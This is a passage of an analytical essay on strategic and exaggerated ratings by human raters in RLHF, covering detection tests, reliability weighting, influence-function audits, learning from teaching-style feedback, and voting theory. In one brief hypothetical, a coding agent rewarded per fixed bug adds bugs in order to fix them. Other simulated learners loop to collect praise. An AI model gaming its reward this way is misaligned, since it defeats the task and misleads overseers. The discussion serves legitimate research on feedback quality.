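The most direct test for strategic feedback is to vary whether raters believe their ratings will train the model. The developer takes two batches of similar replies, randomly chooses one, tells raters that only their ratings of that batch will be used for training, and compares the scores. Because the batches are similar, the developer doesn't need to know the right score for any reply or what other raters think. A strategic rater's scores should differ between the batches, while a sincere rater's should stay about the same, even if that rater is harsh. The music-player experiment and the study of small businesses in India both varied what people were told their answers would be used for, though neither involved rating a chatbot.

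The test is much better at measuring exaggeration across a group than at identifying individuals who exaggerate. Suppose each of 1,000 raters scores 20 flattering replies in each batch, and a rater's scores for such replies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one rater's two averages then has a standard error of 0.63 points. A drop from 7 to 0 would be obvious, but a drop of 1 point could easily be chance. For the whole group, the standard error is about 0.02 points, so even if 5% of raters exaggerated by 7 points, the average drop of 0.35 would be unmistakable. Exaggeration in opposite directions may cancel out in the average, but it will still make the differences between batches vary more from rater to rater than chance would explain.

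Scores could also differ because raters may put less effort into a batch that trains nothing, so the developer should include tasks with known answers in both batches. Lower effort should produce more mistakes on every kind of reply, while steering should shift the scores for one kind in one direction. Lasting habits, like those in the ultimatum games, are harder to deal with. The developer could avoid them by using new raters and showing each only one of the two labels, but could then no longer compare the same person's ratings under both.

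The labels also have to be true, because raters who learn that an earlier label was false have no reason to believe the next one. If the developer promises that the second batch won't influence the model, it can break that promise without training on those ratings directly. For example, it might use them to estimate how much people exaggerate, then correct the first batch by that amount before training. Using them to choose between two candidate models would break the promise too. The developer could instead tell raters that it will use these ratings only to study how people rate, and then keep to that.

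Raters who expect a penalty for being caught can also defeat the test by exaggerating in both batches, and they lose nothing by doing so. A developer that wants to run the test more than once should promise to report results only for the group.

### A test from peer grading

Students who grade each other's work on a curve have a reason to be strategic, because each gains when close competitors do badly. Stelmakh and colleagues designed a test for this that doesn't require anyone to rate twice. For each student, it measures how much the ranking they submitted improved the position of their own work, compared with a random ranking of the same pieces. It then shuffles who wrote what and repeats the calculation, 100 times in their evaluation. If the students' total gain is larger than in nearly all of the shuffled versions, some of them have probably been ranking strategically. The false-alarm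 rate stays at or below a chosen level, here 5%, if students are randomly assigned work to grade and their honest mistakes are unrelated to their own work.

The researchers tried the test on 55 students from a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University, who played a ranking game with instructions to manipulate it. Each game had 20 players, who each ranked four others, and the Borda count combined the rankings. In the first four rounds the other players were bots that ranked truthfully, and in the fifth they were fellow students. At first, about half of the students reversed the true order, which doesn't help on average. By the fourth round, 96% were using the effective strategy of putting their closest rivals last. The researchers repeatedly drew 20 of the students at random and recorded how often the test detected manipulation.

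| Version of the test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| With only the students' rankings | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of who ranked whom. In simulations with many different assignments, the version with impartial rankings also detected the strategies students had used in that round. Neither version can detect manipulation that fails to help the manipulator. A positive result applies to the whole group, so it can't support an accusation against any individual.

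The test doesn't transfer easily to well-intentioned raters. An honest student's ranking of other people's essays shouldn't depend on the student's own essay, so a link between the two is suspicious. But an honest rater's score for a flattering reply should depend on how much that rater dislikes flattery. Well-intentioned exaggeration shifts the score in the same direction as the rater's sincere opinion, so a link between opinions and scores doesn't show that the rater exaggerated. The test would be better suited to raters with a separate stake, such as employees of a company whose model is among those they are comparing.

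### Estimating each rater's reliability

If several people rate each item, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this called reliability-guided preference optimisation. The method assumes that every pair of answers has a true preference, which may be a tie. It estimates the true preferences from the votes, then estimates how often each rater reports them correctly. It uses those rates to improve its estimates of the preferences, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Training gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

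One of their two datasets contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, whose average reliability was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the method with direct preference optimisation raised a small Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the other results also improved, though a Qwen model's score on another benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. These gains suggest the weighting helps overall, but don't show that the raters given less weight were wrong. The lowest scores went mainly to people who had labelled very few items, so a newcomer can be scored as a bad rater simply for having little data.

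A strategic rater might hardly stand out. Suppose one comparison in twenty involves flattery, and a rater agrees with the estimated true preference on 20% of those comparisons and 80% of the rest. Their overall agreement is 77%, which is well within the normal range. If the developer calculated reliability separately for comparisons that involve flattery, the rater would score very low, but so would anyone who sincerely disagrees with the majority about flattery.

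The method also classed 29% of the pairs in that dataset as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and left the ties out of training. Huang and colleagues regard this as removing noise, but if half the raters like a warm reply and half dislike it, the split may be the most useful thing the developer could learn about that pair.

### Tracing what each rating did to the reward model

The usual check on a reward model is how often it agrees with human choices it didn't see in training, but this is a poor way to detect bad labels. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the training labels, agreement fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it mostly intact. Strategic raters are more likely to reverse the close pairs, for instance by rejecting a reply that is slightly better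 but also slightly flattering.

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to look for biased labels. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed about 7% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4% to favour flattering ones in another. They trained a reward model on each version and estimated whether each label made the model better or worse at predicting a small set of trusted choices.

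The method scored a reversed label as more harmful than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and other scoring methods managed about 60%. The researchers also applied the method to the original data, using trusted choices that favoured concise answers. When people checked the 100 labels scored as most harmful, they judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong.

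Min and colleagues needed only fifty trusted choices to detect labels that favoured flattery, but the results depend on who makes those choices. Their trusted choices avoided flattery, so a rater who exaggerates against flattery would look like one of the most helpful people in the pool, while the audit would flag sincere raters who like a warm tone. If the trusted choices came from people who like warmth, the audit would flag the exaggerator along with everyone who honestly dislikes flattery. The audit measures whether a rating pulls the model towards the developer's preferred behaviour, not whether the rating is sincere.

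A developer could avoid taking sides by measuring only how far each person's labels moved the reward gap between flattering and plain versions of the same reply. A strategic rater's labels would move it far in one direction, but so would the labels of someone who had rated far more answers than others or covered subjects that few others did. Dividing by the person's number of ratings corrects for the first problem. Retraining the reward model without each rater in turn would measure each rater's effect more exactly, but would take a lot of compute for a large pool.

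### Raters under strain

Raters' scores can also shift together without their intending it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material could change what raters reward. They offer a hypothesis and an audit plan, but no data yet. They predict that raters under strain will favour replies that comfort people immediately and validate them without reservation.

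Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The share of all ratings favoring that reply then rises by 3 points, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove the shift. If the share started at 50%, the reward gap widens by 0.12. Checks based on agreement can miss this, because people who work for the same contractor under the same conditions may all shift together. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

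The effects of strain on raters could look just like a campaign for a warmer model in the data, but timing may help to separate the two. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for drift within a working session and for changes that follow a rise in distressing prompts. A campaign is more likely to follow news about the model. The randomised labels would help too, since a rater under strain should favour the comforting reply whether or not the rating is used for training. Outsiders can't test the prediction that this preference grows with exposure to distressing prompts, because they would need each rater's work history.

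### How many flagged raters are strategic?

If few raters are strategic, even a fairly good test will flag more sincere raters than strategic ones. Suppose 5% of 1,000 raters are strategic, and the test catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 40 of the 50 strategic raters and 95 of the 950 sincere ones, so 40 of the 135 flagged raters, or about 30%, are strategic. For that share to reach half, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

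A second test with the same error rates would help, but much less if it repeats the first test's mistakes. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, the second would flag 32 strategic raters and 9 or 10 sincere ones among the 135 who failed the first, so 77% of those who failed both would be strategic. But suppose 60 of the 95 sincere raters failed the first test because they hold a minority opinion, and the second test also measures agreement with the majority. All 60 would fail again, and the strategic share would be only about 34%.

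Removing everyone who fails can make the data worse. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 raters sincerely call a flattering reply bad, and the 50 strategic raters also call it bad although they think it is fine. Measured disapproval is then 20%, when the sincere figure is 15%. If 80 of the 95 wrongly flagged raters are sincere critics, removing all 135 flagged raters leaves 80 people out of 865, or 9%, who call the reply bad. The removal turns a 5-point overestimate of disapproval into an underestimate of nearly 6 points.

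### What filters have removed in practice

Fleisig and colleagues measured this problem on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. In one, 123 people judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe, and 15% of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered questions about their work, and 19% were spammers. Three common filters based on agreement or estimated competence often missed the spammers and removed people who disagreed with other raters. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. The filters did best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. Beyond that, they all pushed the average ratings further from those of the genuine raters, and on the survey of crowd workers no filter identified spammers more accurately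 than assuming there were none.

Ghafouri and colleagues report a larger effect. They say in their summary that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the details in their appendix support a smaller number. They repeatedly took the majority vote of five raters drawn from the full pool, the more consistent half or the less consistent half. Compared with the full pool, the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two results together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but only the first result shows the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

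The summary also reports that filtering moves the average rating by 13 points out of 100, but that is the difference between the two halves. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. These are still large effects, but the prompts came from PluriHarms, a dataset that deliberately focuses on borderline cases, where a few votes can easily reverse a verdict.

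The consistency measure would also favour a strategic rater. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme, such as harm to children, with how much they vary in general. But PluriHarms includes both mild and severe prompts, so a careful rater's scores within a theme ought to vary. Someone who gave 100 to every prompt involving children but varied their other scores would count as highly consistent. The rater who always enters 0 for flattery would also count as highly consistent on that theme.

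Removing raters who disagree with the majority can exclude honest people, whose disagreement often has a cause. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Those with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate them as less harmful. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so they are a poor guide to any one person's views. But a developer that removed the harshest raters would still tend to lose people who had experienced abuse, whose judgement of it may be especially valuable.

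Some developers have chosen not to filter raters by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which selected raters partly by agreement in its 2022 work on RLHF, with Anthropic, which let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in its work from the same year. Anthropic chose its workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and banned only a small number whose data was very poor.

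## Reading ratings as teaching

Filters, medians and payments are all meant to prevent or remove exaggerated ratings. A developer could instead assume that the rater is trying to teach the model, and build a learner that infers the lesson. If a rater gave a slightly flattering reply a 0, this learner would infer that the rater wants less flattery, but not that the advice was bad. Whether this works depends on how people teach, which psychologists have studied by having people train imaginary dogs.

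### Training an imaginary dog

Someone who gives a dog a treat for walking towards the house may expect it to want more treats, or to take the treat as a sign that it is going the right way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task that separates these two expectations. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles. It should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, without entering the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 dogs make one move each. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

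Suppose someone gives a dog 0.5 for every correct move and −0.5 for every wrong one. The dog earns 1.5 by walking up, up and right. If it then goes down through two garden tiles, it loses 1, and stepping out of the garden to where it started earns it another 0.5. The round trip earns 1 point in total, and the dog can repeat it. A dog that only wants rewards would put off entering the house, because that ends the game.

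Participants' feedback made this loop worth 1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 left at least one loop profitable. Only one person's feedback looked designed for a dog that maximises rewards.

People might not notice that their feedback lets a dog collect praise by going back and forth until they see the dog do it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using simulated learners that responded to participants' feedback. They ran three versions of the experiment with 180 participants each. Learners that took praise as a sign of a correct move learned the whole task, while learners that maximised reward learned to stay on the path but usually went back and forth collecting praise instead of going into the house. Participants had ten rounds to react, but they did not cut the rewards that caused this problem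 any faster for the reward-maximising learners than for the others. The task could be taught to every kind of learner, since a simulated teacher that gave rewards only for reaching the house eventually succeeded with all of them. The results were similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

Participants reduced their praise once a dog had mastered the task. After seven perfect days in a row, the six-step loop was worth 0.19 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, but participants still praised each correct step.

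### Why sincere raters may be rare

Standard training treats a rating as a measurement of a response's quality and trains the model to score as highly as possible. But nearly everyone in the dog experiments used rewards to tell the learner what to do. If raters do the same with chatbots, many of them choose ratings for their effect on the model, and raters who only report their opinion may be less common than standard training assumes.

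*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that learners should want this kind of feedback. It describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. A student who wrote clearly only to earn praise would stop after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work, but one who took the praise as information about good writing would keep writing clearly.

The dog experiments differ from rating chatbots in several ways. The researchers asked participants to train the dogs, so nobody had to choose between training and answering a question about quality. None of the participants thought they were teaching an AI, although the bargaining games suggest that people also change their behaviour when they think they are. Ho and colleagues also point out that when the learner makes only one choice, nobody can tell from its behaviour which kind of teaching people have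 in mind. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that most training of language models is single-step in this way. The loops matter more for AI agents that work through many steps. For example, a coding agent rewarded for each bug it fixed could earn more reward by adding bugs and then fixing them.

People taught in different ways even in this simple task. According to the 2019 analysis of the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step along the path, including steps away from the house. A learner that expected everyone to follow the first pattern would misinterpret feedback from the second group.

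### Praise that fades

A teacher's response also depends on what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) gave people a similar task and told them that their virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at it. Each dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but wasn't the shortest.

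| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same first step (−50 to 50) |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = value of the action − value of what the learner usually does

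Suppose a chatbot can open its reply to a business plan with lavish praise, a mild compliment or no compliment, and a rater values the three replies at 2, 6 and 9. While the model nearly always praises lavishly, the reply with a mild compliment has an advantage of about 4, so the rater should reward it. Once the model nearly always leaves compliments out, the same reply has an advantage of about −3, so the rater should give it a low rating. Meanwhile, the advantage of the reply with no compliment falls from about 7 to almost 0, so the rater should reward it less.

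Their algorithm, COACH, puts the person's feedback directly into the update that reinforcement learning would otherwise make with an estimated advantage:

change in parameters = learning rate × feedback × gradient of log(probability of the action)

Positive feedback moves the parameters along the gradient, which is the direction that makes the action more likely. Negative feedback moves them the opposite way, and feedback of zero leaves them unchanged. Fading praise does no harm, because it only means the learner has little left to change.

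An older method, TAMER, treats each piece of feedback as an example of the reward that the action deserves. To show how this can go wrong, the researchers used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, by giving many rapid rewards, and to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove off, because one reward was less than it had learned to predict for staying. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. One of the researchers also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, but this trainer was an expert, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary raters.

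The danger for a developer is mixing ratings of different model versions. If raters grade on improvement, a rater whose opinion hasn't changed could give the mild compliment a high score in January and a low one in June. Recording which version the rater was used to would help, because the developer could then add back the value of that version's usual reply. In the example, this gives 4 + 2 = 6 in January and −3 + 9 = 6 in June. The developer would have to estimate those values, for instance by having people compare old and new versions side by side.

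This also suggests that a 0 for a slightly flattering reply can be bad teaching. If the model usually praises lavishly, a mild compliment is an improvement. If COACH's learner keeps a separate preference for each opening, punishing the mild compliment raises its preference for the other openings, especially the one it already uses most. The rater would then be pushing the model back towards lavish praise.

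To teach well, raters need to know what the model usually does. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if feedback equals the advantage, but people can only estimate the advantage from what they see. In the experiment where one dog improved over several days, the trainers' estimates of its ability had a 0.95 correlation with its true ability. But they watched every step the dog took, while a chatbot user sees only a tiny share of the model's replies.

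COACH doesn't prevent exaggeration either, since feedback of −10 moves the model ten times as far as −1. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) accepts only −1, 0 and 1, which limits how far a rater can push the model with one response.

### A game with a shared goal

COACH learns from feedback without modelling why the person gave it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as a game between a person who knows what they want and a robot that has to learn it. Both receive the same reward, determined by the person's preferences, so the person gains by being informative and the robot by working out what the person means.

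In their example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she chose her favourite option will make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

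Her choice gives the robot a better idea of her preferences, even though it isn't her favourite option. Once the robot expects her to choose this way, she does best to make one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from straightforward demonstrations to help the system learn.

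*AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the idea to a much larger problem, training an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, though here too each assistant serves a single person.

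### Two readings of a zero

The same reasoning can apply to a score. Suppose a learner considers three opinions that a rater might have of a reply, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each after seeing a 0. A literal rater almost never gives a 0 to a reply with good advice, but a teaching rater does so 30% of the time if the reply is too flattering. The numbers here are invented.

| Rater's opinion | Probability before the rating | Chance of a 0 from a literal rater | Chance of a 0 from a teaching rater | Probability after a 0, read literally | Probability after a 0, read as teaching |
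|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad throughout | 10% | 60% | 60% | 94% | 33% |
| Good advice, too flattering | 40% | 1% | 30% | 6% | 67% |
| Good as it is | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learner multiplies 10% by 60% and 40% by 30% to get the values in the last column, 0.06 and 0.12, so the second opinion is twice as likely as the first. If sincere scores for the two opinions would be 1 and 7, the learner estimates the reply's quality at 5.0 when it reads the 0 as teaching and at 1.4 when it reads the 0 literally. Reading the 0 as teaching also gives the learner a better idea of what to change.

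The result depends heavily on the learner's estimate of how many raters are teaching. If the estimate is half, the two opinions come out almost equally likely. The learner also has to account for each rater's conventions, since one person may use a 0 to object to flattery while another uses a 4. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes a similar problem in the game with a robot, where there may be more than one stable way to match actions with meanings. A person and a robot using different ones will misunderstand each other.

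### When the learner reads too much into it

A learner that assumes it is being taught can draw the wrong conclusion from behavior that wasn't meant to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk to find out whether it may cross the grass. A literal person who may walk on the grass takes the grass or the pavement equally often, but a person who is teaching always takes the grass, to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is a mistake if the person just happened to take the pavement.

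They prove that, when the person and the robot share a goal, it is worse to read a literal person as a teacher than to read a teacher literally. The proof has two steps:

- A robot that reads literally does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher chooses actions that help such a robot.
- With a literal person, the robot that reads literally does at least as well as one that expects a teacher, because its assumption is correct.

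The case for literal reading was even stronger in data from real people. Sixty people had moved through grids in which tiles of some colours lost them points, and half of them knew that another person would learn from their route. Milli and Dragan used the routes to test how well simulated robots could infer which colours were safe. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot programmed to interpret routes as teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, though that difference was not statistically significant.

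One reason is that people varied. Among those who were trying to teach, the teaching model fitted only 70% better than the literal model did. In simulations, this much variation cut the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. This drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways. A model that allowed for a mixture of literal and teaching behaviour predicted people's routes much better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Similarly, a model of raters can be good at predicting their scores but poor at inferring the opinion behind a particular score.

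These findings are consistent with the dog experiments, where the learners that succeeded treated praise as a judgment of the last move and did not look for a hidden lesson. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) likewise reports that ordinary algorithms, which assume that people are literal, learn more from demonstrations that people intended as lessons.

The proof is less reassuring about exaggerated scores. It assumes that a teacher helps a literal learner at least as well as a literal person would. The woman who makes one paperclip and one staple meets this assumption, but a rater who gives a 0 to a reply worth 7 may not. In the invented example, the 0 leaves a literal learner 94% sure that the reply was bad throughout, when a 7 would have led it to the right conclusion. The rater gets less flattery but misleads the model about the advice. A developer whose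 raters often do this might gain by treating their zeros as possible exaggerations, but it would need good evidence of how its own raters use zeros. If it treats literal raters' zeros this way, it will penalize bad replies too little.

### A separate place for wishes

The learner would have less to infer from ratings if raters could state separately how they want the model to change. For example, a rater could give a flattering reply a 7 and write "drop the compliment" beside it.

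Written wishes also have weaknesses. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's later decisions when given their choices, while another copy, given the instructions instead, predicted 71%. Two choices were as useful as the written instructions.

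Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices, so the main problem was that people found it hard to put their preferences into words. About half of people did better with choices and a quarter with instructions, but when they had to pick a method, they chose the better one no more often than they would have by chance.

A developer should therefore collect both ratings and comments rather than let raters choose which to give. The developer could also have an AI model draft a comment from a rater's past choices and ask the rater to correct it. Preferences about tone may be easier to describe than preferences about risk, in which case written comments would work better for tone than they did in Ellis and Huang's study. Ellis and Huang did not test whether people rate more sincerely when they can also write a comment.

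Another approach is to change how people answer so that their ratings match what the learning method assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this by training people to judge in a particular way and by rewording the question. Rewording had a significant effect only in some settings. A developer could try asking raters separately how good the reply is and whether the model should write more replies like it. Raters could then use the second answer to express emphasis without falsifying the score.

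### More than one teacher

Reading ratings as teaching works best when a model has one teacher, as when an assistant adapts only to its owner. The owner has no reason to mislead the assistant, and both benefit if it learns that the owner's 0 means "good, but less flattery".

The incentives change when several people share a model. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to a robot that is meant to serve several people with different preferences. The robot's goal no longer exactly matches any one person's, so each person may gain by misleading it. The paper simulates two people demonstrating routes on a grid. An honest route was best for the demonstrator when the other person wanted something the demonstrator also liked, but a misleading route was better when the other person wanted something the demonstrator didn't care about.

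When a model has many raters, one rater's 0 may therefore be meant to teach the model or to gain more influence over it. If the model treats every 0 as mild criticism, raters who want more influence will look for a stronger signal, just as they exaggerate more when a decision maker discounts their reports. Fickinger and colleagues show that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem's limit on strategyproof rules also applies when a robot learns from several people's demonstrations, if the demonstrations matter little to those people compared with what the robot does afterwards.

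People have less reason to mislead the robot if they would lose something by doing so. For example, someone who misleads it while making things they will keep ends up with things they don't want. In a follow-up subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) prove that people reveal their preferences honestly if they obtain a large enough share of their rewards through their own work. Raters, by contrast, get nothing from the scores themselves and lose nothing by falsifying them.

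Edits are closer to honest feedback. A user who deletes a compliment from a draft letter gets a better letter and also shows the model what they prefer. Leaving in text they dislike, or cutting text they like, would spoil their own letter. But edits show only what people want in their own letters, so a rater who worries about how flattery affects other people can't express that concern by editing a draft.

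## Deciding whether to correct strategic feedback or welcome it

A rater who worries about how flattery affects other people has a view about how the model should treat everyone. Whether a developer should act on that view depends partly on what it asked the rater to do.

### Three jobs a rater can have

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three jobs that raters may do, each of which calls for a different pipeline. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act on it even if the developer disagrees.

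| Job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | The designers' own answers, or agreement between raters | Majority |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks | The share of raters who say yes |
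| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual default |

A single annotator has no authority over anyone. Coyne argues that a group of annotators can gain authority if it represents the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

Published pipelines include examples of all three. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and they marked down would-be raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. Anthropic's work from the same year comes closer to evidence, because it let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. So does a DeepMind project that asked raters whether replies broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice.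 Coyne's clearest example of authority is jury learning, a method that makes developers choose which groups of people should decide how a system classifies a comment, and in what proportions.

It makes no sense for a developer to tell a panel that it represents the public and then remove the members who disagree with the designers. But a panel's judgments can have authority and also serve as evidence, as a jury's verdict does.

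### What an exaggerated score means in each job

The three jobs in Coyne's paper call for different responses to exaggeration, though the paper isn't about exaggeration. Suppose a developer's policy allows a short compliment at the start of a reply, and a rater gives such a reply a 0 so that the model will flatter less.

If the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgement, the 0 breaches the task. The developer asked how well the reply fits its policy, and the rater instead judged the policy itself. The rater may be right about the policy, but that is a reason to argue for a different one.

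If the rater's job is to supply evidence, the exaggerated 0 makes the measurement less accurate. A developer that wants to know how many people dislike compliments is like a pollster, and a false answer misleads the developer even if the rater meant well.

If raters hold authority, choosing an answer for its effect looks much more like ordinary voting. The question in the table is whether the model should be able to produce a reply, so a rater who considers the effect on the model is doing the job. Fairness between raters still matters, because if the developer takes the mean of their answers, raters who exaggerate have more influence than those who answer the question as asked.

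Many raters don't know whose standards they are supposed to apply. Coyne points out that OpenAI's 2022 instructions asked annotators to ensure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own. A developer that gives such instructions has little basis for accusing raters of breaching the task.

### Reasons to welcome exaggeration

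Dowding and van Hees (2008), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, argue that supporters of democracy shouldn't worry about strategic voting. Their first argument is that it isn't always dishonest. In the 2000 US presidential election, some people who preferred Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore, because Nader had no real chance and they wanted to keep George W. Bush out. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation, because these voters backed a result they wanted to bring about.

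Manipulation is insincere when people misstate their rankings in any other way, such as backing one option to help another. Dowding and van Hees prove that whenever people can manipulate a voting rule, they can do it sincerely, provided the rule meets one condition. If some voters move the winner to the top of their rankings, it must still win, however they rearrange the other options. Choosing the option with the most first places meets this condition. The Borda count, which a pooled reward model resembles, doesn't, because voters who move the winner up one place might also lift a rival from last place to second. The rater who buried a good medical answer beneath a wrong one was manipulating insincerely in this sense. The rater who enters 0 for a reply worth 7 probably is too, since they don't want a model that treats sound advice as worthless.

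A better argument for welcoming strategic ratings is that raters may notice a fault the developer hasn't asked about. Before launching the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy for its hands-on testers, and none of its evaluations tracked it. Some testers had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to good ratings from users. A tester who sees that comments count for less than ratings may reasonably decide to express the next objection by exaggerating a rating.

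But OpenAI couldn't have learned what was wrong from a low score. The company responded by committing to block launches over qualitative concerns, even when the trials with users look good. If it keeps that commitment, testers have less reason to falsify a score.

Defenders of exaggeration can also say that it shows how strongly people feel, which a majority vote ignores. Renault and Trannoy give a principled reason to count strength of feeling. When people have equal weight, the mean of their ideals is the only rule that gives a unanimous group what it wants and keeps the same result when two people's ideals move equally far in opposite directions. A developer who finds both conditions fair should want to average people's ideals.

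When raters exaggerate, weak and strong preferences can produce the same score. Scores would reflect the strength of preferences better if raters could emphasize only a limited number of replies. For example, a developer could let each rater mark five replies in every hundred as especially important, so that a rater who used all five marks on flattery would have none left for anything else.

### Minorities under the mean

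The strongest argument for tolerating exaggeration concerns minorities, whose views may have no effect on a median. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2005) ask when a minority would do better under the mean than under the median if everyone votes strategically. They count a minority as protected if the result moves towards it without passing its median member's ideal. Their concern is partly practical, since a group with no influence through the official procedure may act outside it.

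Suppose 70 of 100 raters want a warmth level of 1 out of 10 and the other 30 want 8. The median is 1. If the pipeline used the mean instead, the 30 would report 10 and the 70 would report 0, giving a result of 3, which is closer to what the minority wants. Renault and Trannoy prove that a minority gains in this way whenever its share of the votes, converted to a point on the scale, lies between the overall median and the median of the levels its members want. Here the minority's share is 30%, or 3 on the scale, which lies between 1 and 8.

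A smaller minority can do worse under the mean than under the median. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, 20 raters want 10, 40 want 7 and 40 want 3. The median is 7. Under the mean, the 60 raters who want 7 or more report 10 and the rest report 0, so the result is 6, which is further from what the 20 want.

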